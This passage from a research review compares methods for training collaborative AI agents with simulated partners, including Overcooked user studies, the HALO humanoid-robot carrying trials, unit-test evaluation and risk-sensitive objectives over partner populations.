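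More varied partners cannot be the whole explanation. In one of the two kitchens, CECP's training partners differed from one another less than those of three rival methods, by the researchers' own measure (0.245 against 0.384 to 0.456). Either the variety of kitchens or the predictions probably mattered more there. But varied settings alone were not enough. In a simpler foraging task with new partners and new goal positions, an agent trained in varied settings with copies of itself scored about half as much as CECP.

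Kang and colleagues tested state blocking with 40 people, who each played 35 one-minute games across seven agents and five kitchens. People paired with the state-blocking agent delivered an average of 2.9 soups per game, compared with 1.2 to 2.6 for the five rival agents with reported deliveries. The best of these rivals had trained almost entirely with copies of itself that made some random moves. Fictitious co-play averaged only 1.4 soups, barely more than self-play, but this version left out the untrained partners that Strouse and colleagues had included. Kang and colleagues also tuned their own method separately for each kitchen.

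*Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026) argues that an agent should recognise and encourage good teamwork as well as tolerate many partners. The training partners earn a bonus for actions that make a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely. A second network estimates which training teams the current game resembles, and the agent earns a bonus when the game becomes more like one of the better teams. Suppose there are two training teams, with quality scores of 0.9 and 0.4. If the resemblance to the better team rises from 30 to 60 percent, the estimated quality rises from 0.55 to 0.70 and the agent earns a bonus of 0.15.

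Sheng and Paleja compared a new agent with GAMMA and a maximum entropy agent in three kitchens. Ten people each played alone with an agent, and another 20 played in teams of two people and one agent. In Pipeline, where onions have to pass through a long chain of steps, single players scored 251.4 with the new agent, 217.0 with the maximum entropy agent and 173.7 with GAMMA. In Forced Coordination, pairs scored 479.1 with the new agent, against 435.1 and 423.0 with the other two. These were the only four significant differences reported in twelve comparisons. In simulated three-agent games in Pipeline, the learned agents scored below a simple human-designed strategy.

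In *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) gave their agent a small set of skills, each lasting several steps. A training bonus rewards the agent for carrying out each skill in a similar way with different partners and for keeping it distinct from the other skills. Of 25 people recruited, 19 completed games with both this agent and one rival agent. The new agent's average score was higher in all five kitchens, by between 30 percent (60.0 against 46.0) and 75 percent (35.0 against 20.0). The researchers report no significance test.

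| Study | People | Rivals tested with people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (CECP) | 73 | 5 | Highest average score in two unfamiliar kitchens |
| Kang and colleagues | 40 | 6 | 2.9 soups per game, against 1.2 to 2.6 |
| Sheng and Paleja | 30 | 2 | Significantly better in 4 of 12 comparisons |
| Ahmad and colleagues | 19 | 1 | 30 to 75 percent higher scores |

Each of the four methods performed best in its inventors' own study, but no study has compared any of them with each other. The ranking of the older methods also differs between studies. Liang and colleagues found that GAMMA beat maximum entropy training when paired with real people, whereas Kang and colleagues found the reverse, as did Sheng and Paleja in Pipeline. More importantly, none of the four trials included a competing method trained on human recordings. The trials show that some simulated partners are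 better for training than others, but they don't test whether simulated partners can replace human data.

### Tests with stand-ins

Real participants are expensive, so researchers also test agents with stand-ins, usually clones of recorded players. The new method again came first with these clones in the studies by Zhang, Kang and Ahmad and their colleagues. Sheng and Paleja instructed the language model GPT-5-mini to play as an agreeable, extraverted or neurotic person. Their agent averaged 186.9 points with these simulated players, compared with 158.6 for GAMMA and 133.7 for the maximum entropy agent.

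The agents that did best with the stand-ins therefore also did best with real people, but scores with the stand-ins poorly predicted how well a team with a person would do. With a clone, Ahmad and colleagues' agent scored about the same in two kitchens, Asymmetric Advantages (112.5) and Coordination Ring (105.6). With people, it scored more than three times as much in the first as in the second (198.2 against 60.0). A designer who used the clone to decide where the agent was ready for use would have misjudged at least one of these kitchens. For a cautious robot, this is a more serious fault than a wrong ranking, because the designer needs to know how bad the bad cases are.

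### A humanoid that trains with its partner

The strongest physical evidence for simulated partners comes from *Learning Human-Robot Collaboration via Heterogeneous-Agent Lyapunov Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026). Its method, HALO, trains a robot and a simulated humanoid at the same time, with the humanoid standing in for the person. They share a reward for moving an object to its destination.

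When two partners learn together, each may chase the other's latest behaviour without ever settling. HALO compares two directions in which the algorithm could adjust the partners' policies. The first, u_ind, combines each partner's own idea of an improvement, worked out as if the other's behaviour were fixed. The second, u_team, is the direction that raises the team's return fastest. The researchers call the mismatch between them the *rationality gap* and measure it as

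V = ½ × |u_ind − u_team|².

Let h be the direction of adjustment in which this gap grows fastest. HALO looks for the adjustment d that is closest to u_ind but still shrinks the gap at a minimum rate, so that h · d ≤ −σV, where σ is a positive setting. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the solution is

d = u_ind − max(0, (h · u_ind + σV) / |h|²) × h.

The formula leaves u_ind unchanged if it already shrinks the gap fast enough. Otherwise, it subtracts the smallest multiple of h that makes the gap shrink fast enough. For example, if u_ind is (1, 1), h is (2, 0), and V and σ are both 1, the formula gives (−0.5, 1). This reverses the sign of the first component and keeps the second, which doesn't affect the gap.

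The explanation for this benefit is open to question. When partners share a reward, the gradient of the team's return with respect to one partner's settings is by definition measured with the other's held fixed, so u_ind and u_team would be the same if calculated exactly. The gap that HALO shrinks must come from the algorithm's approximations of them, so HALO may be correcting estimation errors more than a conflict between the partners.

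The researchers tested HALO on three tasks: pushing an object through an opening at the right angle, carrying one through narrow passages, and manoeuvring a long board by pivoting and shuffling. In simulation, it succeeded in 86.0 percent of runs, compared with 77.1 to 82.1 percent for three other methods that also train both partners. A Unitree G1 humanoid robot then did the tasks with a person, in five trials for each method. In the table, PCGrad is the best of the three other methods, and the scripted version was trained with a moving load that jittered at random instead of a partner.

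| Training | Pushing, average time | Narrow passages, dropped | Long board, dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted partner | 74.2 s | 60% | 100% |
| Learning partner, PCGrad | 65.2 s | 0% | 20% |
| Learning partner, HALO | 61.7 s | 0% | 20% |

During the long-board trials, the person stopped without warning. HALO and PCGrad, the robots trained with a learning partner, usually waited, and each dropped the board in one of five trials. The robot trained with a scripted partner dropped it in all five. This difference is large but only just statistically significant (p = 0.048 by Fisher's exact test), and part of it may be because the scripted version also received less information about its partner. HALO and PCGrad performed similarly, though HALO was a few seconds faster and tilted the load slightly less.

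HALO is closer to self-play than to fictitious co-play, because the robot learns with a partner that is learning to suit it. The two could therefore develop private conventions too. Carrying a shared load probably allows fewer such conventions than working in a kitchen, because the load limits what either partner can do. The trials support training with a partner that reacts, but five runs per method cannot show how well the robot would work with many different people.

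### What a good average can hide

All of these studies judge agents mainly by average score. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) argue in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* that average score is not enough to judge agents that have to be robust. If an agent that usually scores 100 gets stuck and scores zero in one game out of a hundred, its average falls by one point, which is less than the usual difference between two training runs.

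Knott and colleagues adapted *unit tests*, which programmers use to check that one part of a program behaves properly, to test agents in Overcooked. The designer lists unusual things a partner might do and unusual situations the team might reach, then checks whether the agent responds sensibly to each. They used the tests to evaluate three proposals for making agents more robust, and found effects that the average score generally did not reveal.

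A collaborating robot could have unit tests for a person who forgets a component, stops halfway through a lift or reaches for a tool too early. Simulation suits these tests because the designer can create these situations on purpose instead of waiting for someone to produce them. The designer doesn't need to know how often people forget components to see that a robot should not get stuck when they do. But the designer has to think of each case, which is also a weakness of hand-written human models.

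### How common is each kind of person?

Simulated partners are quick to produce. Kang and colleagues' agent took about two and a half hours to train for each kitchen, while the HABIT recordings run to 164 hours. Simulation can also supply behaviour that a small group of participants would never show. But it requires a simulator and a known reward, and Strouse and colleagues warn that the method may well produce poor partners if the reward does not match how people approach the task.

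The missing frequencies are harder to make up for. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) formally describes the problem: the distribution of human policies is unknown, and a pool of artificial partners only approximates it. The handover example shows the possible consequences. Each row of the table describes a population that a designer might build from the same three kinds of partner, and the other columns give the policy that each objective selects.

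| Attentive, hesitant, erratic | Highest average | Highest CVaR at 20% | Smallest maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 15%, 5% | Fast | Moderate | Moderate |
| One-third each | Moderate | Wait | Moderate |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | Fast | Fast | Moderate |

With CVaR, the robot may choose any of the three policies, depending on the share of each kind of partner the designer included. A "20 percent risk level" refers to the worst fifth of an invented population and has no known relation to the worst fifth of real encounters. Minimax regret and the worst-case criterion do not depend on these shares, so each leads to the same choice in every row. Simulated partners therefore fit Rigter's robust objective better than the risk-sensitive one, although even the robust choice depends on which partners are in the set.

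A little human data can show roughly how common different kinds of partner are. Liang and colleagues used recordings of people to adjust which partners GAMMA draws from its generative model, so that the agent trained more often with human-like ones. This agent scored highest of all those they tested with new human players. The result is the most direct evidence that human data is still useful when the simulated population is already varied.

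The recordings can only reweight behaviour the generative model can produce. In one test, the artificial partners used to build GAMMA's model had never learned to cook with tomatoes. The agent trained with that model did not learn to either, and it played poorly with people. More samples from the same model would not have fixed this, though the agent still played better than one trained directly with those partners.

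*Optimal Behavior Prior* (2022) starts its human model from near-optimal play and uses recordings to learn how people depart from it. The model therefore needs fewer recordings than a clone trained from scratch. However, the main dataset was simulated to represent 20 pairs of people, so the experiment does not show how many recordings of real people the model would need.

Reweighting also works best for common behaviour, because a few dozen recordings still cannot pin down how rare erratic people are.
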